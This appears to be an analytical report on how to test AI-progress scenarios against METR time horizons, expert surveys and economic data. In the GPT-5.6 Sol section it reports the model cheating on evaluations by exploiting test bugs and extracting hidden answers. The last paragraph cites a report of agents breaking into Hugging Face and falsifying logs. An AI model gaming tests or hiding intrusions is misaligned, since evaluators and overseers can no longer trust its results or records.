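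- **Progress Accelerates:** AI matches or surpasses people at most or all cognitive work, though robots still lag in many roles. The analogue is the cost of DNA sequencing, which fell faster and faster.

Hobbs and colleagues give no probabilities and do not claim that the four scenarios cover every plausible future. They interviewed nine experts, whose expectations for 2030 mostly matched the Slows or Continues scenarios. All nine thought a wide range of outcomes plausible, and they had little confidence in their own predictions.

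### Nine scales of human ability

The scores use the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, which are still in a trial version. A network of AI researchers, psychologists and other experts developed them. Each indicator runs from 1 to 5, where 5 means roughly human level. The scores are expert judgements of how well the best systems match the description of each level, not averages of test results.

Most of the names are self-explanatory. Metacognition is the ability to judge one's own reasoning and know what one does not know. Physical manipulation means handling objects, and robotic intelligence means acting independently in a natural environment, including around people.

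| Indicator | Late 2024, and Stalls in 2030 | Slows | Continues | Accelerates | Digital-Only AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
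| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

The 2030 scores are hypothetical. Hobbs and colleagues chose them to show roughly what each scenario would mean on the OECD's scales.

Only problem solving and metacognition have a different score in each of the four main scenarios. A language score of 4 would be evidence against Stalls, but it would not distinguish Slows from Continues. The two robotic scales stay at 2 in both Stalls and Slows, so a score of 2 would not distinguish those scenarios. If there is only enough money to re-score two abilities in 2030, problem solving and metacognition are the best choices.

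The last column shows Digital-Only AI, one of eight variants in which abilities improve unevenly. Progress continues on cognitive tasks but not on physical ones, and vision stays at 3 because AI still struggles to interpret complex real-world scenes. Someone who tracked only problem solving would conclude that Continues had happened, while someone who tracked only robots would conclude that Stalls or Slows had.

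Whole-number scores also hide a lot of change. In Slows, AI gets better at storing and retrieving key facts, but its score for knowledge, learning and memory stays at 3 because the gain is less than one level. That scale also combines very different skills. AI systems already process and retrieve large volumes of data extremely well but largely lack continual learning, the ability to keep building skills after release.

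The scales end at level 5, which is human level, so Hobbs and colleagues could only write "greater than 5" in seven of the nine rows for a variant called Superintelligence.

The starting point is also a problem, because the first column describes AI in late 2024, but Hobbs and colleagues treat it as the 2025 level when they calculate each scenario's gain. By October 2025, when they stopped collecting evidence, AI systems had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. If experts re-scored problem solving today and gave it a 3, part of the projected rise might have happened before the scenarios begin.

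### Rebuilding the extrapolation

The time horizons are easier to check, because Hobbs and colleagues derived them from measured values with simple rules. For software tasks, they started from 137 minutes, the horizon at a 50 percent success rate that METR had measured for GPT-5, and a doubling time of seven months. (Their annex also gives GPT-5's horizon as 217 minutes, probably a misreading of 2 hours 17 minutes, which is 137 minutes.)

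In the Stalls trajectory, the horizon doubles once and then stays level. In Slows, each doubling takes 30 percent longer than the one before. In Continues, every doubling takes seven months, and in Accelerates, each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before.

The formulas below are a reconstruction, since the paper contains none. They assume that the clock starts in October 2025 and runs for 56 months, to June 2030. The horizon after *t* months is:

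horizon = 137 minutes × 2ⁿ

Here *n* is the number of doublings so far. In Continues, *n* is *t* ÷ 7, so there are eight doublings in 56 months. The horizon grows by a factor of 256 to 35,072 minutes, or 24.4 days of 24 hours.

If each doubling takes *r* times as long as the one before, the durations form a geometric series:

t = 7 + 7r + 7r² + … + 7rⁿ⁻¹ = 7 × (1 − rⁿ) ÷ (1 − r)

Solving for *n* gives:

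n = log(1 − (1 − r) × t ÷ 7) ÷ log r

For Slows, *r* is 1.3. After 56 months the bracketed expression is 1 + 0.3 × 8 = 3.4, so *n* is 4.7 doublings and the horizon is 58 hours. For Accelerates, *r* is 0.9 and the expression is 1 − 0.1 × 8 = 0.2, so *n* is 15.3 doublings.

| Scenario | June 2026 | June 2028 | June 2030 | Published value for mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | 4.6 hours | 4.6 hours | 4.6 hours | 4 hours |
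| Slows | 5.0 hours | 22 hours | 58 hours | 2 days |
| Continues | 5.0 hours | 54 hours | 585 hours | 24 days |
| Accelerates | 5.1 hours | 127 hours | about 90,600 hours | over 1 month |

The first three results match the published ones if Hobbs and colleagues always rounded down. They seem to have done so, because twice their starting value for mathematics is 238 minutes, which appears in Stalls as 3 hours.

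The formulas do not reproduce the published values for every other kind of task. For driving, which starts at 93 minutes and doubles every 20 months, they give 11 hours in Continues, but the published value is one day. For navigating websites, they give four days instead of the published 14. The paper does not explain the differences, so the reconstruction is reliable only for software.

The Accelerates trajectory needs a cap because its doubling times add up to a finite total. The first doubling takes 7 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, so the total approaches 7 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 70 months. The first ten doublings take about 46 months, the next ten take about 16, and all later doublings fit into the following eight and a half. The formula therefore gives an infinite horizon in August 2031.

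Hobbs and colleagues cap the measure at 43,830 minutes, or roughly one month, because they assume that it breaks down beyond that length. The cap makes two very different futures look alike. Without it, the value given as "over 1 month" would be about 155 times as long as the one given as "24 days".

They call the 10 percent figure "relatively arbitrary." They say the Accelerates scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling came 30 percent faster than the last, in 2034 if each came 3 percent faster, and in 2037 with no acceleration.

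These dates cannot refer to month-long tasks, since Continues reaches those in 2030 without acceleration. All the dates fit a threshold of about 20 doublings, a millionfold increase, which would mean tasks that take a person more than a thousand years of full-time work. If Hobbs and colleagues calculated the dates that way, they extended the trend far beyond the task length at which they consider the measure useful.

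The choice of a seven-month doubling time matters as much as the acceleration. Seven months is the average since 2019, but METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the source of the starting values, gives about four months for software. With a four-month doubling time, Continues would have 14 doublings by June 2030 instead of eight, and its horizon would be 64 times as long. METR also warned that the result for any single benchmark in that comparison was fairly noisy.

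### Calendar months and working months

The paper's month of 43,830 minutes is 730.5 hours, a twelfth of a calendar year with nights and weekends included. Its days are 24 hours long, so twice the starting value for science questions, 24.7 hours, appears as one day in Stalls.

METR, however, measures horizons in working hours, so an eight-hour task fills a working day. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* converts a horizon of 270 hours to nearly seven full-time working weeks. The OECD paper's conversion would make it 11 days.

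The paper's month is therefore about 4.4 times as long as a working month of 167 hours (a twelfth of a 2,000-hour year). In working time, the 58 hours in Slows are just over seven days instead of two, and the 585 hours in Continues are about three and a half months instead of 24 days.

In the Continues trajectory, AI does tasks that take a professional roughly a month. This description understates what the trajectory's own extrapolation implies. On that path, the time horizon passes a 167-hour working month in May 2029, but doesn't pass a calendar month until August 2030. The middle trajectory in the UK government's scenarios also mentions tasks of a month or longer, so comparing it with the paper requires converting the units first.

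### Claude Opus 4.5 and the plateau

Stalls is the most testable of the four trajectories, because its software horizon never rises above twice GPT-5's. In November 2025, METR measured OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, still well below that level. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 the same month. METR added the model to its public chart on 19 December and published a second measurement, on its enlarged task set, in January. The OECD paper appeared on 3 February.

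The second reading was 320 minutes, which is above the plateau of 274 minutes. But the plateau comes from GPT-5's score on the original tasks, and GPT-5 also scored higher on the new ones. A fair comparison has to use the same tasks for both models:

| METR's task set | GPT-5 | Twice GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 138 min | 276 min | 289 min | 110–1,268 min |
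| Enlarged | 214 min | 428 min | 320 min | 170–729 min |

Claude Opus 4.5 barely passed the plateau on the original tasks and fell well short of it on the enlarged set. Both intervals include either result. They are wide partly because long tasks are scarce and hard to calibrate. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in the enlarged set that take eight hours or more, and it estimated the times for the rest.

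Newer models soon made the result clearer. On 20 February, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart with a reading of 12 hours. This was well above the enlarged set's plateau of just over seven hours, though the wide interval around the reading left some doubt. By May, Mythos Preview's reading was at least twice the plateau. Within about three months of publication, METR's readings had therefore passed the level at which software ability stays until 2030 in Stalls.

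Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025, and the first reading above the plateau came two months later, so they did not ignore evidence available at the time. But a ceiling only one doubling above the present level allows seven months of growth at the paper's own rate, and less if the trend is faster, so a scenario for 2030 could fail before it was published.

### Three readings of GPT-5.6 Sol

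In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests for its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

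The time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts:

- **As failures**, which is METR's usual rule, the 50 percent horizon is 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- **Left out**, it is 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. Several of the most informative long tasks then have no data at all.
- **As successes**, it is over 270 hours.

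METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It believed the model was not far ahead of its competitors, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI shared. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR reported that the review did not change its conclusions.

The value for Slows in June 2030 is 58 hours. By METR's usual rule, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached about a fifth of that, so the scenario would still hold. If cheating counts as success, the model had reached more than four times the 2030 value, four years early. If the cheating attempts are left out, whether the model exceeded the value also depends on the task set. Its 71 hours is above 58, but the 2030 value would be 90 hours if Slows started from GPT-5's 214 minutes on the enlarged task set. Anyone writing a resolution rule for software ability therefore has to decide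 how to treat cheating before the test is run.

None of the readings could have identified the right scenario in June 2026, because the four paths had hardly separated in the reconstruction. On the enlarged task set, they run from 7.1 hours for Stalls to 7.9 for Accelerates, and METR's interval of 5 to 40 hours contains all of them. Even in June 2028, Continues will be only about 2.4 times as high as Slows, while the top of METR's interval is eight times the bottom.

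The reading of 11.3 hours is above all four paths, as were the readings for Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. A simpler explanation than Accelerates is that the seven-month doubling time was too long from the start. With METR's estimate of about four months, GPT-5's 214 minutes would have doubled twice between October 2025 and June 2026, to 14 hours. Steady growth at that rate, with no acceleration, fits the readings about as well as any path could be expected to.

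GPT-6 Astra provides stronger evidence against the published version of Slows. Faisal gives its horizon as a working week, or 40 hours. Slows does not reach that level until September 2028, even if it starts from GPT-5's higher score. The comparison again uses results from different task sets, and it relies on a second-hand report.

### Plateaus that could still come

Readings above the Stalls plateau rule out a stall at that level on the kind of task measured, but progress could still stop at a higher level. Hobbs and colleagues mention a future in which AI advances rapidly until 2027 and then plateaus. The causes they give for Stalls, such as weaker gains from larger models, a shortage of computing power or a collapse in investment, could still occur. Capabilities would then be much higher than in the Stalls narrative, but governments would face the same end to progress.

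The software readings also don't cover robots. For a simulated robot arm, Hobbs and colleagues started from 1.8 minutes and gave 2030 values of 3 minutes in Stalls, 1 hour in Slows, 2 days in Continues and over a month in Accelerates. These values differ enough to separate the scenarios, but a simulated arm does not have to deal with clutter, bad light or people. The experts they interviewed expected slower progress on physical tasks because training data are scarce.

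Of the seven kinds of task, only driving takes place in the physical world. METR found that its horizon doubled only about every 20 months. The driving horizon is a poor indicator for telling the faster scenarios apart because its published value is one day in both Continues and Accelerates.

There is no time horizon for social interaction. None of the seven kinds of task requires an AI system to join a conversation between several people, remember who they are or notice that someone is upset. A variant of Slows called Socially-Limited AI has the same scores as Slows, except that social interaction stays at 2. Even if METR measured software horizons perfectly, it could not distinguish the two scenarios. There is no time horizon for creativity either. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that their task categories do not correspond directly to the nine indicators, so a long software horizon cannot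 be converted into a score on the OECD's scales.

Even for software, the gap between test tasks and real work matters, and Naam found that it was widening. OpenAI's internal time horizon at an 80 percent success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Someone who judged Slows by real research tasks might therefore find it more plausible than someone who used METR's tasks. The scenario's narrative describes AI as an assistant in everyday work, but its numbers come from test tasks, so the narrative and the numbers could eventually match different scenarios.

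A better condition for a stall would measure growth instead of a fixed level. For example, the condition could be that the best software horizon in June 2030 is less than twice the best one in June 2028. The horizon grows over those two years by a factor of 2.6 in the reconstructed Slows path and 10.8 in Continues, so a threshold of two separates a stall from both. This condition would also detect a plateau that began in 2027 or early 2028, whatever level AI had reached by then. Robotics and social interaction would need their own conditions.

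The comparison would have to use the same tasks for both years, and the tasks used in 2028 will probably be too easy by 2030. Testers would then need to retest the best 2028 model on harder tasks. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, it could not retest some older models because their developers had withdrawn them.

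## Economic indicators and expert forecasts for each scenario

The OECD did not assign probabilities to its trajectories or set a rule for deciding in 2030 which one had come about. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to do both for three scenarios of its own by asking experts to predict how a panel of experts would vote on which scenario had come about.

### Scenarios decided by a vote

The institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers, with superforecasters and members of the public for comparison. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, published the first results from its 339 experts. One question, first asked in June 2025, described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030:

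| Area | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | good literature reviews, but few workable new ideas | semi-autonomous laboratories make quick, incremental advances | years of research take months or days |
| Freelance software jobs | about half of those that take a person 8 hours | almost all that take a person up to 5 days | AI beats every human freelancer |
| Writing | decent short stories | novels that need only normal editing | novels of prize-winning quality |
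| Driving | no car can drive everywhere a person can | robotaxis can | robotaxis are also far safer than people and can leave the road |
| Household robots | slowly load a dishwasher in some homes, with occasional help | do so in any US home as fast as most people | work in any home in the world and fix the plumbing |

Under the survey's definition, AI has a capability only if it costs no more than a human professional working for the same time and is typically as reliable. The scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it.

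The experts forecast what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the general level of AI progress. They were not asked how likely the events in the table were. Their average forecasts were 23 percent for rapid and 28 percent for slow, which leaves 49 percent for moderate.

A vote is a reasonable way to resolve such a question because no dataset covers novels, laboratories and dishwashers together, and somebody has to weigh them against each other. Naming the judges in advance helps. But LEAP is a three-year project that began in June 2025, so unless the institute extends it or reconvenes the panel, the surveys will stop about two and a half years before the vote.

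### What a share of the votes means

Critics of the question pointed out that a scenario can be the best match without having occurred. If AI had stopped improving in 2025, the slow scenario would still be the closest of the three and ought to win the vote. The 28 percent therefore covers every outcome from complete stagnation to the slow scenario exactly as written. Votes for the rapid scenario would also include outcomes far beyond its description.

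They also objected that the slow scenario is already demanding. It requires robots that can load dishwashers and software that can do half of all day-long freelance jobs at a competitive price. One critic noted that forecasters on Metaculus, who tend to expect fast progress, did not expect comparable household robots until mid-2032. Yet Murphy and colleagues summarised the scenario as a plateau close to current capabilities. Calling it "slow" and placing it at the bottom of the scale may have led respondents to treat it as the minimum and shift their answers upwards. To measure that effect, the institute would have to ask the question in a second form.

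Some respondents, by contrast, thought the slow scenario had already come about. Recent results give them more support on software. GPT-6 Astra completes roughly half of the METR test tasks that take a person a working week, while the slow scenario requires AI to complete half of the freelance jobs that take a person eight hours. However, freelance jobs are messier than METR's tasks, and a software test provides no evidence about robots. A panelist in 2030 may well find that software matches one column of the table and household robots match another, and the voting rule does not specify how to weigh them.

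A more technical objection was that the institute had presented shares of the vote as probabilities. Suppose a forecaster is certain that 60 percent of panelists will vote for moderate and 40 percent for slow. The right answer to the question is 60 percent for moderate, although the forecaster is completely sure that moderate will win. If forecasters average over the outcomes they consider possible, the answer for each scenario is:

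expected share = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome × scenario's share of the vote in that outcome)

Two people can both answer 23 percent for the rapid scenario and still disagree about its chance of winning. One might see a 23 percent chance that every panelist votes for it, and so a 23 percent chance that it wins. The other might be sure that 23 percent of panelists will vote for it and that it will lose.

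Forecasters may also have given the most likely result instead of an average. Someone who saw a 51 percent chance of a unanimous vote for rapid and a 49 percent chance of a unanimous vote for slow might answer 51 percent, the average share for rapid, or 100 percent, the most likely share.

One of the report's authors, writing in a personal capacity, defended most of the design, arguing that three scenarios keep the survey short, that the panelists could understand that "best matching" includes slower and faster worlds, and that LEAP has other questions with more precise outcomes. The author also argued that asking about the panel's future judgement lets the institute reward accurate forecasts on a matter that has no objective measure.

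The expected share is the probability that a panelist picked at random in 2030 will choose the scenario. It differs from the probability that the scenario wins the vote and from the probability that it occurs. The author agreed that the published results needed the "best matching" qualification. By early December 2025 the institute had reworded them, stating that the average expert expects 23 percent of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

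### Five groups and a reworded question

The institute's next large study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026; a working paper of the US National Bureau of Economic Research, NBER), used the same three scenarios but avoided the problem of vote shares. Respondents gave the probability that each scenario would be the most common choice of an expert panel at the end of 2030, so a forecaster certain of a 60–40 vote would give the leading scenario 100 percent. The other two objections still apply, and nobody has committed to holding the vote, because respondents were told only to imagine the panel.

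The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took about eight hours to complete. Its final sample included 69 academic economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. On average, the economists gave slow progress a 39 percent chance, moderate progress 47 percent and rapid progress 14 percent. Superforecasters gave slow progress 45 percent and rapid progress 13 percent, while the public gave rapid progress 18 percent.

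These answers were not fully independent of LEAP's. The survey showed respondents LEAP's preliminary averages of about 30, 48 and 22 percent before they answered, and the economists' figure for the moderate scenario is almost the same as LEAP's.

In February 2026, LEAP's panelists answered a shortened version of the survey. The median economist among them gave rapid progress a 20 percent chance and slow progress 25 percent, compared with 10 and 40 percent in the main study. Karger and colleagues suggest that expectations may be speeding up, but they also note that the two samples differ. The difference in samples seems the more likely explanation, because LEAP's experts already gave rapid progress an average of about 23 percent in 2025, and their median in February was 20 percent. An average and a median are not strictly comparable, but these figures show no sign of a jump.

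Both surveys ended before the strongest models of 2026 appeared, and at least one of LEAP's capability forecasts now looks far too low. In 2025, the median expert expected AI to score 75 percent on FrontierMath by 2030. GPT-6 Astra has already far exceeded that score on the benchmark's hardest tier. This error is a reason to doubt the 14 percent probability given to rapid progress, but it affects the study's conditional forecasts less, because they describe what would happen to the economy if progress were rapid.

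### Growth, work and wealth if progress is rapid

The table gives the median economist's forecasts for the United States. For growth and productivity, "2030" means the yearly average over 2025–2029 and "2050" the average over 2045–2049.

| Measure | Recent value | 2030, slow | 2030, moderate | 2030, rapid | 2050, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Growth in labour productivity | 1.9% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.2% | 4.0% |
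| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% | 55.0% |
| Unemployment rate | 4% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Workers' share of economic output | 55.5% | 55.0% | 54.0% | 52.0% | 45.0% |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 3.4% | 8.0% | 12.9% | 24.2% | 62.0% |
| AI's share of electricity use | 1% | 2.3% | 4.9% | 7.4% | 15.0% |

Economists also expected the richest tenth of households to own 75 percent of US wealth in 2030 and 80 percent in 2050 if progress is rapid, up from 71 percent in 2023. All of these changes would be large, but most have precedents. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the top tenth last owned 80 percent in 1939, and the last decade in which the economy grew by more than 3.5 percent a year was 1992–2001.

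AI experts, meaning the company and policy groups together, expected growth of 5.3 percent in the late 2040s. No group's median was close to the 30 percent a year that some writers on AI consider possible. In their written reasons, economists most often said that earlier technologies such as electricity took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

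Even if AI progress is slow, economists expect the participation rate, the share of adults working or looking for work, to fall to 59.2 percent by 2050, mostly because the population is ageing. A threshold of "below 60 percent by 2050" would therefore be met in every scenario and would not help distinguish them. Karger and colleagues attribute only the gap between the slow and rapid scenarios to AI. That gap is 4.2 percentage points, or about 11 million of roughly 270 million adults, which they round to 10 million jobs.

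The Congressional Budget Office, however, projects a participation rate of 62.2 percent in 2050. Measured from that baseline, a fall to 55 percent would mean about 19 million fewer people in the labour force. An official in 2050 could therefore attribute a loss of either 11 million or 19 million workers to AI at the same 55 percent rate, depending on the baseline.

The forecasts also depend on who responded. Only about 3 percent of the invited experts completed the survey, and the economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited. The researchers corrected for this by giving more weight to experienced and North American respondents. Under the rapid scenario, the correction lowered the economists' forecast for participation in 2050 from 58 to 55 percent, a change almost as large as the difference between their rapid and overall forecasts. It also lowered their forecast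 for growth in 2050 under that scenario from 4.0 to 3.5 percent.

### Why GDP separates the scenarios poorly and late

A difference of one percentage point in growth has a large effect over time. Karger and colleagues calculate that the economy of 2050 would be 25 percent larger with rapid progress than in the economists' overall forecast. But someone trying to identify the scenario around 2030 would learn very little from GDP.

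Part of the reason is that the scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the growth forecast covers 2025–2029. Even if progress is rapid, most of that period will be over before the scenario's capabilities exist, and companies will need more time to put them to use.

The forecasts also overlap heavily. Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how much. Suppose that the economists' combined forecasts are bell curves. For rapid progress, the curve is centred on 3.3 percent growth with a standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points. For slow and moderate progress together, it is centred on 2.3 percent with a standard deviation of 1.4. (The standard deviations come from the study, and 2.3 is the average of the slow and moderate medians, weighted by their probabilities.)

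| Average growth, 2025–2029 | Likelihood ratio, rapid against the rest | Probability of rapid, starting from 14% |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3% | 0.9 | 13% |
| 5.0% | 3.1 | 34% |

Growth that exactly matched the forecast for rapid progress would slightly lower the probability of rapid progress. The economists are so unsure how rapid progress would affect growth that their forecasts cover a wide range, and no single growth rate in that range is very likely. Even growth of 5 percent a year, about twice the recent rate, would leave rapid progress less likely than not.

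The study's own breakdown of the uncertainty leads to the same conclusion. It uses an identity from statistics:

total variance = average variance within the scenarios + variance between the scenarios' averages

For growth in 2025–2029, 94.9 percent of the variance lies within the scenarios and 5.1 percent between them. Even if economists knew whether progress would be rapid, they would be nearly as unsure about growth as they are today.

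In the same calculation, economists' disagreement about how the economy would respond within a given scenario accounts for 16.1 percent of the variance, while their disagreement about which scenario is likely accounts for only 0.3 percent. Most of the rest comes from each economist's own uncertainty. Karger and colleagues present this as evidence against Cunningham's 2025 argument that people disagree about AI's future effects mainly because they disagree about how capable it will become.

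The evidence behind those numbers is weaker than it appears, since two economists may have pictured different machines when they read "rapid". The method would count that as a disagreement about economics. The researchers acknowledge this limitation but think it is small, because respondents who departed from the scenario text mostly did so in the same way, by assuming better software and worse robots than it described.

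Each additional year of data reduces the uncertainty about average growth only slightly. If yearly growth typically varies by two percentage points around its long-run average, a five-year average has a standard error of 2 ÷ √5, or 0.9 points, which is about 70 percent of the 1.3-point difference between the rapid and slow scenarios. It would take 16 years of data for a one-point difference to be twice the standard error.

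Two other rows of the table look more promising. The economists' forecasts for assisted work hours and for AI's share of electricity are about three times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. But the study reports no spread for these forecasts, so nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio from them. LEAP's median expert also expected 18 percent of work hours and 7 percent of electricity by 2030 in an overall forecast that didn't assume rapid progress. Someone using the economists' table would take those values as signs of rapid or nearly rapid progress. Both measures also track the use of AI, which regulation or high prices could hold down however capable AI becomes.

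### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

Some economists have looked for signs of much faster growth in the structure of the economy, where they might appear before GDP takes off. The Nobel laureate William Nordhaus did this in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He used "singularity" to mean a point after which growth keeps accelerating because computing improves ever faster and spreads through the economy.

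In his model, economic growth depends on how easily information technology can replace other things. If it replaces them easily, people and firms spend more and more on it as it gets cheaper, and the whole economy starts to grow as fast as computing. If it does not, the parts of the economy that improve slowly, such as nursing or housing, take up a growing share of spending and hold growth back. The two cases produce different patterns in economic statistics.

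The table lists his main tests. The last column compares them with what the median economist in the NBER study expects if AI progress is rapid.

| Measure | Before a singularity | Nordhaus's finding | Economists' forecast for 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of spending on information goods | rises | no clear rise | not asked |
| Productivity growth | speeds up | no | 4.0% a year, up from 1.9% |
| Capital's share of income | rises towards 100% | yes, slowly | about 55%, up from about 45% |
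| Information technology's share of capital | rises | yes, slowly | not asked |
| Capital relative to output | rises ever faster | no | not asked |
| Wage growth | speeds up | no | not asked |

Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near. Most of his tests failed, and the two measures that moved in the right direction moved so slowly that extending their trends still put a singularity many decades away.

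Nordhaus's data predate generative AI, and the economists' forecasts serve as a partial update. If progress is rapid, they expect productivity growth to double and capital's share, which the table measures as all income that does not go to workers, to rise by about ten percentage points. Two of the tests would then start to give different results. Wages might not keep up. The study's nearest measure is median household income after inflation, which economists expect to reach $87,000 in 2030 and $100,000 in 2050 in that scenario. That is growth of only about 0.7 percent a year, much slower than the economy as a whole. Household income is an imperfect stand-in for wages because it also depends on how many people have jobs.

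How useful the tests are depends on whether the past is a guide to how easily AI can replace people. Nordhaus estimated this from decades in which computers did calculations and stored records but could not manage a project or run a laboratory. If AI learns to do such work, the relationship he measured could change, and the yearly statistics would show the change only later. The tests are therefore better for confirming that a transformation is under way than for warning of one.

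### A new question about adoption

AI adoption responds sooner than GDP, but survey results depend on how the question is phrased. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they have recently used AI. Until November 2025, it asked about AI used in producing goods or services, and then it broadened the question to include any business function. An accountancy firm whose staff used a chatbot only to write advertisements could truthfully have changed its answer from no to yes without changing how it used AI.

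The reported share of firms using AI jumped from roughly 10 to roughly 17 percent. If a scenario published in early 2025 had included the condition "at least 15 percent of US firms use AI by the end of 2026", measured by the Census survey, the new wording alone would have met it. Someone reading a chart without its footnotes would see a sudden rise in adoption, as the rapid scenario might lead them to expect.

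An analyst who needs one continuous series can multiply the new figures by the ratio of the old reading to the new one, here 10 ÷ 17, or 0.59. A later reading of 34 percent would then correspond to 20 percent under the old wording. But this assumes the ratio stays the same. If firms start with marketing and office work and bring AI into production later, the ratio will rise, and the scaled series will understate adoption. The bureau could check whether the ratio is changing by asking some firms the old question and others the new one for a year or two.

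A change of method can shift a data series even when the question stays the same. LEAP's panelists saw a baseline of 2 percent for the share of work hours assisted by generative AI in 2024. The researchers behind that estimate later revised it to a range of 1.6 to 6.6 percent, and Murphy and colleagues adopted the midpoint, 4.1 percent. The NBER study used 3.35 percent for the same year. The median expert's forecast of 18 percent for 2030 is nine times the original baseline but only about four times the revised midpoint. A resolution rule for adoption therefore needs to specify the exact wording of the question, the edition of the data, and what to do if either changes.

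### Young workers and the problem of attribution

Many scenarios claim that AI will cause job losses. The employment of young workers has become the main evidence in the dispute over this claim, and Karger and colleagues summarise both sides. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in 2025 that, after generative AI spread, employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13 percent relative to other workers. Older workers in the same occupations were largely unaffected.

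A relative decline in employment can occur with or without job losses. If employment in exposed jobs fell by 6 percent while the comparison group grew by 8 percent, the relative decline would be 13 percent. It would also be 13 percent if employment in exposed jobs stayed flat while the comparison group grew by 15 percent. Only the first case is consistent with young people losing existing jobs.

Humlum and Vestergaard looked for the same pattern in Denmark and found a similar decline. But their data also showed which employers had adopted generative AI, and the decline was not strongly linked to adoption. If AI were replacing young staff, one would expect the largest losses at the firms that use it. Something else may have reduced hiring in these occupations. In the United States, for example, the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates sharply in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT,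 and higher rates tend to hurt the technology companies that employ many young programmers.

The Danish result does not fully rule out AI as a cause. A firm might stop hiring because it expects to use AI next year, or because it has lost customers to a competitor that already does. In both cases, young workers would lose opportunities at firms that don't use AI. Denmark's labour market also differs from America's, so the same decline could have different causes in the two countries.

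Pay in the exposed occupations rose while employment fell, and researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from this. Murphy and colleagues suggest that fewer people may have been offering to do the work, since employers who simply needed fewer workers would have less reason to pay more. The NBER study, which shares several authors with the LEAP report, interprets the same finding as a fall in employers' demand, with firms keeping a smaller and more experienced staff. That change in staff can raise average pay even if nobody gets a raise. If a firm with ten juniors on $50,000 and ten seniors on $100,000 stops employing five of the juniors, its average pay rises from $75,000 to about $83,000.

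Broader data show little effect from AI so far. Gimbel and colleagues found in 2025 that the mix of occupations in the United States had stayed roughly stable. The economists in the NBER study did not expect a large effect on young people's unemployment. Their median forecast for workers aged 20 to 24 in 2030 is 9 percent if AI progress is slow and 11 percent if it is rapid. Both figures are within the historical range, and a mild recession could produce the same difference.

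A scenario tracker can avoid part of the problem by recording job losses and their cause as separate conditions. The job-loss condition could compare the employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in a fixed list of exposed occupations with that of older workers in the same jobs. The cause condition needs a comparison chosen in advance, such as whether employment fell further at firms that had adopted AI than at similar firms that had not. Based on the 2025 studies, the job-loss condition would probably have been met and the cause condition would not.

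## Measuring social and political conditions

Statistical offices disagree about how to count jobs or AI use, but they can define what they are counting. Public trust, cooperation between countries, concentration of power and human control over AI are much harder to define, and scenarios often differ in these conditions.

Whether people control a military AI system depends on how control is defined. An officer who must approve every strike the system recommends has control if that means the authority to refuse, but may not if it means independent judgement, especially if the officer has ten seconds to decide and has never refused. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, raises this problem in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, warning that without clear limits, commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under wartime pressure.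 Concentration of power is just as open to dispute, because an analyst could measure a company's share of the world's computing power, its revenue or its influence over governments, and one may rise while another falls.

A single decision can also change political conditions suddenly. On 12 June 2026 the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Analysts can project computing power from past trends because data centres take months or years to build, but nobody had a comparable data series for projecting a government directive.

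Some of the evidence may be staged. A government that wants to look cooperative can announce talks and let them lapse. AI systems can also tamper with records. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to conceal the break-in by falsifying logs.

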